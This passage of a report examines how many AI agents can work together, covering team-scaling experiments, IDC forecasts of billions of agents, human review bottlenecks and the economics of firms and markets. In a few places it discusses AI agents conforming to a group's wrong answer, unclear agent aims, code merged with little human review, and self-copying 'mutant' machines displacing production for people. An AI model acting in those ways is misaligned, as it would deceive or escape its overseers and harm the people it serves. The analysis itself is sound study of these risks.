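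Another reason to divide work is that small models are cheaper. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one and can do 80 per cent of the steps in a job. Using it for those steps cuts the cost of the job by 72 per cent, so dividing the work saves money unless coordination costs at least that much. The small model only has to do its steps well enough, not better than the large one would. The saving also depends on the price gap between the models, which developers can change.

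### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of test tasks and four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, a program joined the agents' answers without comparing them. *Centralised* teams had an orchestrator, *decentralised* teams debated as equals, and *hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and members who could also talk to each other. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so its members had fewer steps each.

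| Kind of work | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, a team of agents could search regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, while a single agent worked through them in sequence and covered less. The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the stock of materials, which every agent could already see, and a third did the work. Teams also did worse than single agents at repairing software, by 2 to 15 per cent.

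Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45 per cent. If so, better models would make teams less useful on today's tasks, though customers might respond by giving them harder ones. The threshold is only a tendency, since decentralised teams did about 6 per cent better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents averaged 62.9 per cent. The analysis explains a little over a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back to test it. The two sets of programming tasks used only 20 problems per configuration, so one problem could change a score by five percentage points.

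The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

#### When no agent has all the information

Kim and colleagues could give a whole problem to one agent, but in *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) each agent held only part of the data and had to exchange messages with the others to find the answer. The 1,620 experiments covered 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with between 2 and 100 agents. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a short result from each of the others. On the middle level, each agent mainly needed information from its neighbours. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent might need information from any other.

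Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that received all the data. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the teams lost these shares of the single agent's success rate:

| Agents | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |

Tests with larger teams used more data in total, so the single agent also did worse in them. When given all the data that 50 agents would share, it succeeded only 27 to 33 per cent of the time. A single agent may therefore not be a good option for a company with more data than one agent can handle.

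In Liu and colleagues' test, most agents had little trouble sending messages, but they often stopped too early or combined the information wrongly. In one run, an agent submitted an answer after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. In another, 100 agents working on the same calculation gave 12 different answers. The test was stricter than most jobs because every agent had to produce the complete answer, whereas an employer usually needs it only once. The agents organised themselves, and the study did not test fixed hierarchies.

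#### The cost of larger discussions

If every agent in a team can talk to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible connections. That is 28 connections for eight agents and 496 for 32. If one of the 32 agents coordinates and handles all communication, the team needs only 31 connections, but the coordinator may be unable to keep up. On Silo-Bench's hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent emerged as a leader, because the leader had too much data to process.

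Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had up to eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn, each reading everything said before. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the number of tokens, because twice as many agents each had about twice as much to read. With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall.

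Long inputs can reduce a model's accuracy, so Li and colleagues added filler text to make every discussion equally long. Accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. They conclude that coordination caused the decline. But they asked only 17 algebra questions, three times each, so the decline was from 37 correct answers to 33, which could easily be chance.

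Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used between 1 and 32 agents to build web applications and found that token use *per agent* was lowest with around eight. They call this the most efficient size, but a customer pays for the whole application, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. The test of team size did not measure the quality of the applications, so it cannot show whether larger teams were worth the extra tokens.

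#### How many independent opinions?

Agents can also work on the same question instead of dividing it, as they did when MAKER took several votes on each move. Voting helps only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is worth. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. If N agents give answers with correlation ρ, the effective number is

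N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 4.4 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 5.

When thirty copies of one small model revised their answers after seeing one another's, they were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.8 agents. On mathematical word problems, thirty copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' were equivalent to about 6 agents. Teams that mixed models from three developers could exceed this limit.

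This number mostly measures how varied the answers are, so agents that agree because they are all correct also count as few agents. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, the copies had a correlation of about 0.97 before any discussion. The number also doesn't cover teams whose members do different parts of a job, but the result does weaken MAKER's assumption that mistakes are independent.

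#### How much do these tests resemble real work?

Most of the test questions have an exact answer that a program can check, and many of the models are smaller or older than the best of 2026. The experimenters also chose in advance how each team was organized, even for tasks that barely needed a team. A manager can instead look for a better way to divide the work. Sumner, for example, divided most of the Bun port by file, so agents rarely needed to consult one another.

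The tests also mostly measure accuracy or token use rather than speed, and a company may pay more to finish a job sooner. The tests support the claim that coordination takes substantial resources when the parts of a job depend heavily on one another. They don't establish a maximum team size, because jobs with nearly independent parts can use many more agents.

### Could agents make coordination cheaper?

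If agents can negotiate, write contracts and monitor results at little cost, both the division of work and the size of firms could change. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. A firm does a task itself when that costs less than buying it in the market.

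Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do most of this work very cheaply. Suppose coordinating a translation costs a company £30 per document with an outside translator and £20 with its own staff, so it uses its staff. The company should switch to outside translators if agents cut these costs to £5 and £10, but keep the work in-house if agents cut them to £15 and £5. Cheaper transactions could therefore make firms smaller or larger, depending on which cost falls more.

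*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why AI agents might make firms larger. Economists' explanations for why one big firm doesn't produce everything mostly concern human limitations. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot put into words, and may shirk when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. A company can also copy an improvement in one agent to all the others, which gives large companies an advantage. The paper cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which, as the cost of maintaining many different skills within one firm falls, an economy of specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms active in many industries.

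In Becker and Murphy's model, a team can include workers from several firms. Lower coordination costs would therefore allow more agents to share a job, whether firms grew or shrank. In the earlier example, halving these costs raised the best team size from 100 to 400.

Both papers describe possibilities, but neither measures how much agents have reduced these costs. The experiments give some reason for doubt, at least for the models they tested. Silo-Bench's agents could exchange messages easily but still failed to combine the information. Agents may even do something like shirking. Li and colleagues cite work by Shehata and Li in which agents went along with a group's answer even when they had worked out the correct one themselves. Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve, so companies might still need to monitor agents closely.

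Lower transaction costs could also increase J, the number of jobs running at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on work that people would never have attempted, such as comparing dozens of quotes for a small repair. They also warn of congestion. For example, if every job seeker's agent applies to ten times as many vacancies, employers receive ten times as many applications for the same number of openings.

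### Human review as a limit

People can read only a limited amount of what agents produce. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each result and checks 24 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes two hours per job and runs day and night finishes 12 a day. The reviewer can keep up with only two agents, even if the company can afford more. If the reviewer checks only one result in ten, they can keep up with 20 agents.

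*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged (added to the company's code). The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and wanted more software, so neither computing power nor demand was an obvious obstacle.

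By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement. AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adoption increased output 1.46-fold. They consider this closer to an upper bound than a typical result, because conditions at the company were unusually favourable.

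The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code:

| Measure | Early 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
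| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers handled more work mainly by giving much of it less attention. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a typical one took more effort to read properly.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure doesn't capture unnoticed faults, or code that works now but will be hard to change later. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out such problems.

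The study suggests that human attention limits the number of agents only if people insist on reviewing the work themselves. When reviewers could not keep up, the company sent more code to AI reviewers and began approving some of it automatically. Open-source projects have also merged work without much human checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the existing code got these pull requests approved faster than core members did.

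*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to keep people involved without having them read everything. Independent auditors would select important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. A team that could not explain the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done would have to stop developing that piece until it could. One audited piece might include hundreds of agent runs, so the number of agents could keep growing as long as someone understood what they had produced together. Bodkin and colleagues have not tested the audits and know of no AI company that makes further development depend on one.

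## Forecasts of billions of AI agents and what they assume

In May 2025 the market research firm IDC predicted that there would be 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. Microsoft sponsored the forecast, according to a source note in Magnusson's *AI-status 2025* (2025), a Microsoft sales presentation. The company had a commercial interest in the forecast because it sells agent software. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025) reported the number when Microsoft announced new features for Copilot Studio, its software for making agents. Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Unveils New Tool To Help Companies Manage The Coming Surge* (2025) repeated it as Microsoft's expectation that November, when the company launched Agent 365, a program for keeping track of agents.

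IDC's own later forecasts were different. In August, IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) forecast a tenfold increase over five years in the "number and complexity" of the agents that enterprises buy or build. In December, IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) gave the first results of a new model, which forecast just over 1 billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That is fewer than in the forecast Microsoft sponsored, although it is for a year later. IDC's article on the model doesn't mention the earlier forecast or explain the change.

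Baidu, the Chinese search company, had an interest in a third set of figures, which came from IDC. In May 2026 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed measuring AI progress by "daily active agents", meaning agents that complete useful tasks each day. Two months later, IDC released a report on this measure at a conference where Baidu was showing its own agents. Wallstreetcn's *From Token to DAA* (2026) reports IDC's numbers as 28.6 million agents in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030. IDC's Chinese analysts had already published the 2025 and 2030 numbers as counts of active agents, so IDC had probably renamed an existing forecast.

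The revised forecast implies about 430 million agents in 2028, a third of the original forecast, if the number grows at a steady rate from 79.4 million in 2026 to 1 billion in 2029. Part of the gap may come from what IDC counted. A caption in the December article refers to active agents per day, which would leave out agents that people set up and then forgot.

### Dividing the totals

IDC's December model also projects that in 2029 the agents will account for 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion "Tokens/Calls" a day, at a delivery cost of $68 billion a year. If there are exactly 1 billion agents, the amounts per agent are as follows.

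| Quantity in 2029 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Actions per agent per day | 217 |
| Tokens per agent per day | 3,700 |
| Tokens per action | 17 |
| Delivery cost per agent per year | $68 |
| Delivery cost per million tokens | $50 |

Seventeen tokens is about a dozen English words. An agent normally reads far more than that, in instructions and material about the case, before it acts. The average could still be right if most actions are ordinary program steps that don't involve a language model. For example, if one action in a hundred uses 1,700 tokens and the rest use none, the average is 17.

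IDC's total is also very small compared with what people already use. China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). That is 38 times IDC's figure for all the world's agents in 2029. Google reported about 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, about 32 trillion a day. These totals include chatbots, search and other uses that IDC's model leaves out. But agents tend to use far more tokens than chats, so it would be surprising if a billion of them used less than 3 per cent of what China was using three years earlier.

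The unit may explain the problem, because elsewhere in the article IDC refers to "token and API call loads". An API call is a request from one program to another and can involve thousands of tokens or none, so a total that mixes tokens and calls has no clear meaning.

Prices give some support to the idea that the 3.7 trillion are mostly calls. According to the South African news site IT-Online, IDC expects Chinese companies that sell access to models to handle 40,000 trillion "Token calls" in 2026 for about 18.6 billion yuan, or about 7 US cents per million. The December model's $50 per million is over 700 times as much, even though IDC expects costs to fall. If the $50 pays for a million calls instead, each call could use roughly 700 tokens at the Chinese price, which is believable. However, CnTechPost reports the same Chinese total in tokens, so IDC may use "calls" to mean tokens in one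 place and requests in another.

The Chinese analysts' version of the forecast makes the token figures harder still to accept:

| Worldwide | 2025 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 28.6 million | 2.216 billion | 77-fold |
| Tasks per year | 44 billion | 415 trillion | 9,400-fold |
| Tasks per agent per day | 4 | 513 | 120-fold |
| Tokens per year | 500 billion | 153 million trillion | 300 million-fold |
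| Tokens per task | 11 | 368,000 | 32,000-fold |

The agent and task figures fit the December model fairly well. Forty times 28.6 million is 1.14 billion, and at the growth rate in the table, agents would complete about 67 trillion tasks in 2029, compared with 79 trillion actions in the December version. But the token total for 2030 is over 100,000 times the December figure for 2029. It also doesn't match IDC's stated growth rate of 3,418 per cent a year, because going from the first token total to the last would take nearly 4,900 per cent a year. At least one of the token figures must be a mistake or measure something else.

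### What counts as an agent

IDC's Chinese analysts divide business agents into four kinds. *In-application* agents come built into software that a company already uses, such as its customer database. *Standalone* agents are separate products that work across several systems. Employees assemble *custom-configured* agents on a platform that needs little or no programming, and developers build *bespoke* agents from scratch for a particular purpose.

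Built-in agents are the most common kind today, but IDC expects custom-configured agents to be the most numerous by 2030. According to Dou's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year*, IDC forecasts more than 350 million business agents in China by 2031. Of these, 200 million would be custom-configured, up from 3 million in 2026. An employee can make one by describing a routine and connecting the agent to some documents. Microsoft's customers made over a million custom agents in one quarter of 2025, by the company's count, but that figure doesn't show how many were still in use a month later.

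Microsoft's definition is also broad. In Magnusson's slides, an agent is a "micro-service" that takes in messages, may call other programs, and sends messages back. Both a tool that sorts incoming email and a system that runs a factory would qualify.

Suppose an insurer uses one agent to handle 36,000 claims a day, and each claim takes the agent 40 minutes. The insurer configures the agent once but has to run many copies of it at the same time.

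| What the insurer counts | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Configured agents | 1 |
| Copies running at a given moment | 1,000 |
| Copies started in a day | 36,000 |

The claims are the same in every row. If a new model handles each claim in 20 minutes, the number of copies running at once falls to 500, so better agents can lower the count. If the insurer uses separate agents to read the claim, check for fraud, decide the payment and write the letter, the number of configured agents rises to four, though customers get nothing more.

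IDC's *Completing the agentic journey* (2025), a conference presentation, has several slides on "the 'how many agents' question". The slides list four things the answer could depend on: how many areas of a business use agents, how many uses each area has, how many applications the company converts, and how many answers it needs. A company could get a different total from each.

### Demand and supervision

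A billion agents would need far more work than agents do now. IDC expects the cost of an action to fall by 87 per cent, presumably from its 2025 level, so the same money would buy 7.7 times as many actions. Over the same period, the number of actions would rise about 1,800-fold, if IDC's 44 billion tasks in 2025 are comparable with its actions in 2029. If the lower cost alone caused this rise, the price elasticity of demand would be about 3.7, slightly above Bessen's earliest estimate for steel. Demirer and colleagues' short-run estimates for tokens were only just above 1.

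So cheaper work can explain only part of the forecast. At an elasticity of 1, the fall in price would raise the number of actions 7.7-fold. The remaining growth of more than 200-fold would have to come from better models, new products and companies that had never used agents. The use of artificial light had that kind of growth, but it took most of a century.

People also could not check most of this work. The reviewer in the previous section read 24 results a day. At that rate, checking 217 billion actions would take 9 billion reviewers, more than the world's population, and even checking one in a hundred would take 90 million. IDC doesn't expect companies to try. In *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, Perilli (2026) advises them to move from a "human in the loop", who approves what an agent does, to a "human on the loop", who supervises and steps in when something goes wrong. IDC also estimates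 that 14 per cent of the world's 2,000 largest companies can continuously verify their agents' decisions today, and forecasts that 70 per cent will be able to by 2028.

### Adoption so far

Surveys show that many companies use agents, but their estimates of how many vary widely. In December 2025 IDC reported that 40 per cent of American enterprises and 27 per cent of Chinese ones had agents in production. By July 2026 the share was 95.4 per cent of enterprises in another IDC survey, with agents in 11 workflows on average, according to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026). Some of this increase is probably real, but such a rapid rise also suggests that the surveys used different questions or sampled different companies. In April 2026, in *IDC Highlights New AI Research at Directions 2026*, Whalen still described most enterprise adoption as early and uneven,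 but expected agent deployments to "reach the billions" by 2029.

The word "agent" seems to mean different things in the survey and the forecast. If each of the 11 workflows had one agent, it would take about 7 million such enterprises to reach the 79.4 million agents IDC estimates for 2026. The companies in the survey spend close to $118,000 a month on running AI models. If all of that went on the 11 workflows, each would cost about $129,000 a year, the same as 1,900 agents in IDC's 2029 forecast. The typical agent in that forecast must therefore do very little, or cost far less to run than companies pay today.

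Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026) collects some less optimistic figures. McKinsey, a consultancy, found that only 23 per cent of organisations had expanded their use of agents beyond early trials, and Gartner, another research firm, forecast that 40 per cent of agent projects faced cancellation by 2027. Neither figure contradicts IDC's forecast. If 40 per cent of the billion agents never appeared, there would still be 24 times as many as in 2025. Gartner's forecast also counts projects rather than agents, and a company might cancel one expensive project with a single bespoke agent while its staff make 500 small ones.

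Gartner's figure is more useful as evidence about which kinds of work suit agents, but using it that way requires knowing whether the cancelled projects were large or small, and the total doesn't separate them. If companies mostly abandoned ambitious projects and kept routine ones, that would support the idea that growth will come from small tasks.

### What the forecasts reveal about task size

A billion agents that each cost $68 a year would seem to be doing small tasks, and the December model's 17 tokens per action is consistent with that. The Chinese analysts' figures suggest large tasks instead, because tokens per task grow 32,000-fold while the number of agents grows only 77-fold. The analysts expect each agent to take on heavier tasks with longer chains of decisions. Both forecasts come from the same firm, and they differ in their token figures, which are the least reliable part.

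Even with better data, counting actions, as IDC does, or work units, as Salesforce does, wouldn't show how large each assignment was. The types of agent are a little more informative about size. The most numerous type, custom-configured agents, probably have mostly narrow jobs, since employees build them around routines they already know. IDC expects bespoke agents to be the least numerous but to handle some of the most valuable and sensitive work. It also expects demand for standalone agents to grow as companies want whole jobs done across several systems.

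Buyers seem to want agents to do both larger tasks and more of them. Perilli reports an IDC survey of 2,296 technology buyers in June 2025, in which 51 per cent hoped that agents would automate more than menial tasks, which would tend to make tasks larger. In the same survey, 38 per cent hoped to do more work than their human staff could, which could simply mean more tasks.

The number of agents is a particularly poor guide to how many of them are ambitious. A thousand agents with open-ended goals and wide discretion might account for much of the risk, but they would be only one millionth of the billion that IDC forecasts, too few to change the published total.

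## How markets and companies pursue open-ended aims through limited human roles

Many narrow jobs can add up to an aim that none of the workers has, so a count of agents would not show what they pursue together. Companies already work this way with people. At a bread company, a buyer orders flour within a budget, a baker fills the day's orders, an accountant closes the books each month, and the managing director has a profit target for the year. Each job has a stated result and an end point.

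The company as a whole may have no such point:

1. Staff do limited jobs for agreed pay.
2. The owners keep whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Ownership puts no upper limit on this amount.
3. The owners or managers invest some of the profit in more ovens, more shops or another business, which can bring in more profit.
4. If the company stops improving, competitors can take its customers, or someone who expects to run it more profitably can buy it.

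A company can pursue profit without limit even if its owners' wants are limited. Pension funds own shares in many companies, and their members may want only a comfortable retirement. A fund manager's job may be to outperform other funds, and no amount of profit guarantees that the fund will stay ahead.

Suppose three companies start with the same capital and each earns 10 per cent a year on it. One reinvests all its profit, one reinvests half, and one pays everything out to its owners. After 50 years the first has 117 times its original capital, the second has 11 times, and the third has what it started with. The first then holds 90 per cent of their combined capital, although none of them changed its policy. In practice, returns usually fall as a market fills up, as they did for Bessen's cloth makers, so the first company would have to keep finding new products. The third company's owners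 might also invest their payments elsewhere, in which case their money would keep growing even though the company did not.

### Survival without ambition

The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition can shape an economy even if nobody in it plans well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, though no traveller can. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveller has changed course.

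Companies that lose money disappear in a similar way. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that this did not affect how many people they employ. Companies that already used more machinery and less labour now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average company ends up with fewer workers relative to its capital, as if managers had responded to wages. Alchian added that companies copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that their mistakes in copying sometimes produce something new.

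In this account, a company needs to make a profit, but not the highest possible one. It has to do better than its actual rivals, and Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. The pressure on a company therefore depends on who else is competing. A bakery can close early for decades if the other bakeries do too, but not once it has to compete with one that is open 24 hours a day.

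### How a price joins separate decisions

Prices can combine limited decisions into the best overall result without anyone calculating it. Suppose a company has 120 hours a week on a powerful computer to divide among three teams. Each extra hour is worth less to a team than the one before. For a team that already has x hours, the next is worth £(100 − x) to team A, £(80 − x) to team B and £(60 − x) to team C.

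An administrator announces a price, p, and each team asks for hours until one more would be worth only p. Team A therefore asks for 100 − p hours, B for 80 − p and C for 60 − p. If the requests total more than 120 hours, the administrator raises the price by 20 pence for each excess hour and asks again.

| Round | Price | A | B | C | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 210 |
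| 2 | £28.00 | 72 | 52 | 32 | 156 |
| 3 | £35.20 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 134.4 |
| 4 | £38.08 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 125.8 |
| Eventually | £40.00 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |

At £40 the computer time is worth £7,600 a week to the teams together, compared with £7,200 if each simply got 40 hours. No other division is worth more. Let v(x) be the total value to a team of the x hours it chooses at the final price, and let y be its hours under any other division. Since the team chose what was best for it at that price,

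v(x) − p × x ≥ v(y) − p × y.

Adding this up across the three teams cancels the payments, because both ways of dividing the hours use 120 in total. The total value of the chosen hours is therefore at least as high as under the alternative.

Each team solved a small problem with a clear end. Team A stopped at 60 hours and never learned what the others were doing. The administrator knew only the requests and the number of hours available.

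The method can fail. If the administrator raised the price by £1 for each excess hour, it would jump from £10 to £100, at which nobody would want any time, and then swing between £0 and £120 forever. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that price adjustment may never settle even in a simple economy, and that Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that people have reasons to misstate what they want. If team A asked for only 45 hours, for instance, the price would settle at £32.50. Team A would be £225 a week better off, but the total value to the three teams would fall by about £169.

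The total also leaves out anyone who isn't bidding. If team C's work harms the neighbours, the price takes no account of it.

Dividing 120 hours is a bounded problem, but it becomes part of something open-ended when the company uses the resulting profit to buy more computers and the teams then find uses for them.

### Traders who bid at random

The three teams at least chose sensibly, and Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much sense traders need. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computerised trading, Sunder set up a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students, mostly from business, traded an imaginary good in a *double auction*, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each of the six buyers knew privately what a unit was worth to them, and each of the six sellers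 knew what it would cost them. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked their teacher to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's program had one line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and what the unit was worth to it. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise anything.

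Twelve copies of the program achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, much the same as the students. (The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost.) Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a mistake and, according to Sunder, spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none changed the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

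A simpler auction shows that random bids can work so well because mistakes that waste more value happen less often. Suppose one item is worth £100 to one buyer and £20 to another, each bids at random up to that value, and the higher bid wins. The second buyer wins 10 per cent of the time and each win wastes £80 of value, so the average loss is £8. If the item is instead worth £80 to the second buyer, that buyer wins 40 per cent of the time but each win wastes only £20, so the average loss is still £8.

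The worst case is a large crowd of rivals who each value the item at £50. One of them nearly always bids close to £50, so a rival wins about half the time and the average loss is £25. This matches the minimum efficiency of 75 per cent that Sunder gives for auctions where the highest bid wins. In the simplified double auction that he and Gode analysed, where sellers also name prices, the minimum is 81 per cent. Handing out the goods at random could bring efficiency close to zero.

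Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute what the experiment showed. Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget that the market imposes. But a real buyer may have more money than the good is worth to them, and no market organiser knows that value or would stop them from overpaying. The limit is a rule that traders themselves follow, never to accept a loss. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the market was no longer efficient. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 in a model in which traders learn a little from past bids.

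*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original result but finds that it depends crucially on a detail of the trading rules that earlier readers missed.

Both objections weaken the claim that market rules are enough by themselves, but they do not change the finding that traders who aim only to avoid a loss can together come close to the best possible allocation. For AI, this means that giving every agent a modest goal does not guarantee a modest result from the group. However, the random traders had fixed values and costs and stopped trading once nobody could gain from another trade, so they do not show endless expansion.

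### Is a company an unbounded optimiser?

*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* describes the popular view that companies are already a form of misaligned superintelligence, one that people have experience living with. The reasoning is that companies outperform individuals at many mental tasks and pursue profit, which differs from human welfare.

The comparison overstates what companies can do. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says they come closest to what Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, although he reserves that term for groups far more powerful than any today. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies excel at work that many people can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world champion at the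 board game Go, because it could do little more than pick its best player. The article suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so a company may be worse at strategy than its own chief executive.

Companies also don't pursue profit without limit, because the people in them want other things. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it risks prosecution or would take too much effort. Arbital gives the extreme example of a company that could gain from having a rival's chief executive killed. Whoever arranged the murder would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the shareholders.

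Organisation theorists made a similar case from ordinary business decisions. Herbert Simon argued that managers are satisficers, who settle for a good enough option because they lack the time and information to find the best one. Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition whose members want different things. The sales department, for example, wants large stocks of every product, while the finance department wants as little stock as possible. In their account, companies often deal with such conflicts one at a time and never rank all their goals. In good years they also build up slack, such as spare staff and generous expenses, which a strict profit maximiser would not allow.

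Alchian's argument is consistent with all of this, because a company can survive with some slack as long as its rivals have some too. Maximising payouts to owners can even shorten a company's life, since it leaves nothing in reserve for a bad year.

But companies do have strong reasons to grow. Hadfield and Koh quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits encourages "continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm". Competition can also push companies to grow, because one that is satisfied with its size may lose customers to one that isn't, and then have to cut costs or close.

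A company's long survival is weaker evidence of relentless effort than it seems. Alchian used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, among enough companies, some would last a century by luck.

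A typical company is a poor example of an unbounded optimiser, but it belongs to a process with no obvious stopping point. If one bakery's owners decide they have enough, their rivals and investors can carry on. As Hadfield and Koh pointed out, many of the limits on a company come from the people in it. An automated company could therefore be closer to an unbounded optimiser than today's companies are. Arbital lists some ways a superintelligence might differ from a corporation, such as faster thinking and copies that cooperate perfectly, and warns against concluding that it would be no more dangerous.

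### What staff contribute besides labour

Human staff can refuse an order or report it to a journalist or regulator. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 employees, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of stopping it by refusing or reporting it. The plan then has a 13 per cent chance of going ahead. If 100 copies of one AI model did the same work and all made the same decision, the chance would be 98 per cent.

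Employees do not decide fully independently, because they share a workplace culture, fear losing their jobs, and often see too little of a plan to object to it. Arbital cites tobacco companies as businesses that repeatedly harmed outsiders even though people staffed them. It adds that staff would be far more likely to balk at a plan that threatened everyone, themselves included. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse harmful work more dependably than a frightened employee would. If each copy had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the copies' shared judgement would stop more plans than the 100 employees do. But all the copies would miss the same cases, so their refusal depends on whether the training covers the plan in question.

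People also limit how fast a company can move, because they get tired, sleep, take holidays and need time to explain things to one another. The delay costs the company money, but it also gives outsiders longer to notice what the company is doing.

Workers spend most of their wages on food, housing and other things they need, so companies earn money by producing those things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which production stops meeting human needs. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to more than replace themselves, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

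The machines in this model spread without plotting against anyone, because prices do not reflect the difference between productive investment and mere multiplication. This depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutant machines, so a better test or a rule against self-copying machines might prevent it.

### Christiano, Critch and Kulveit on losing control

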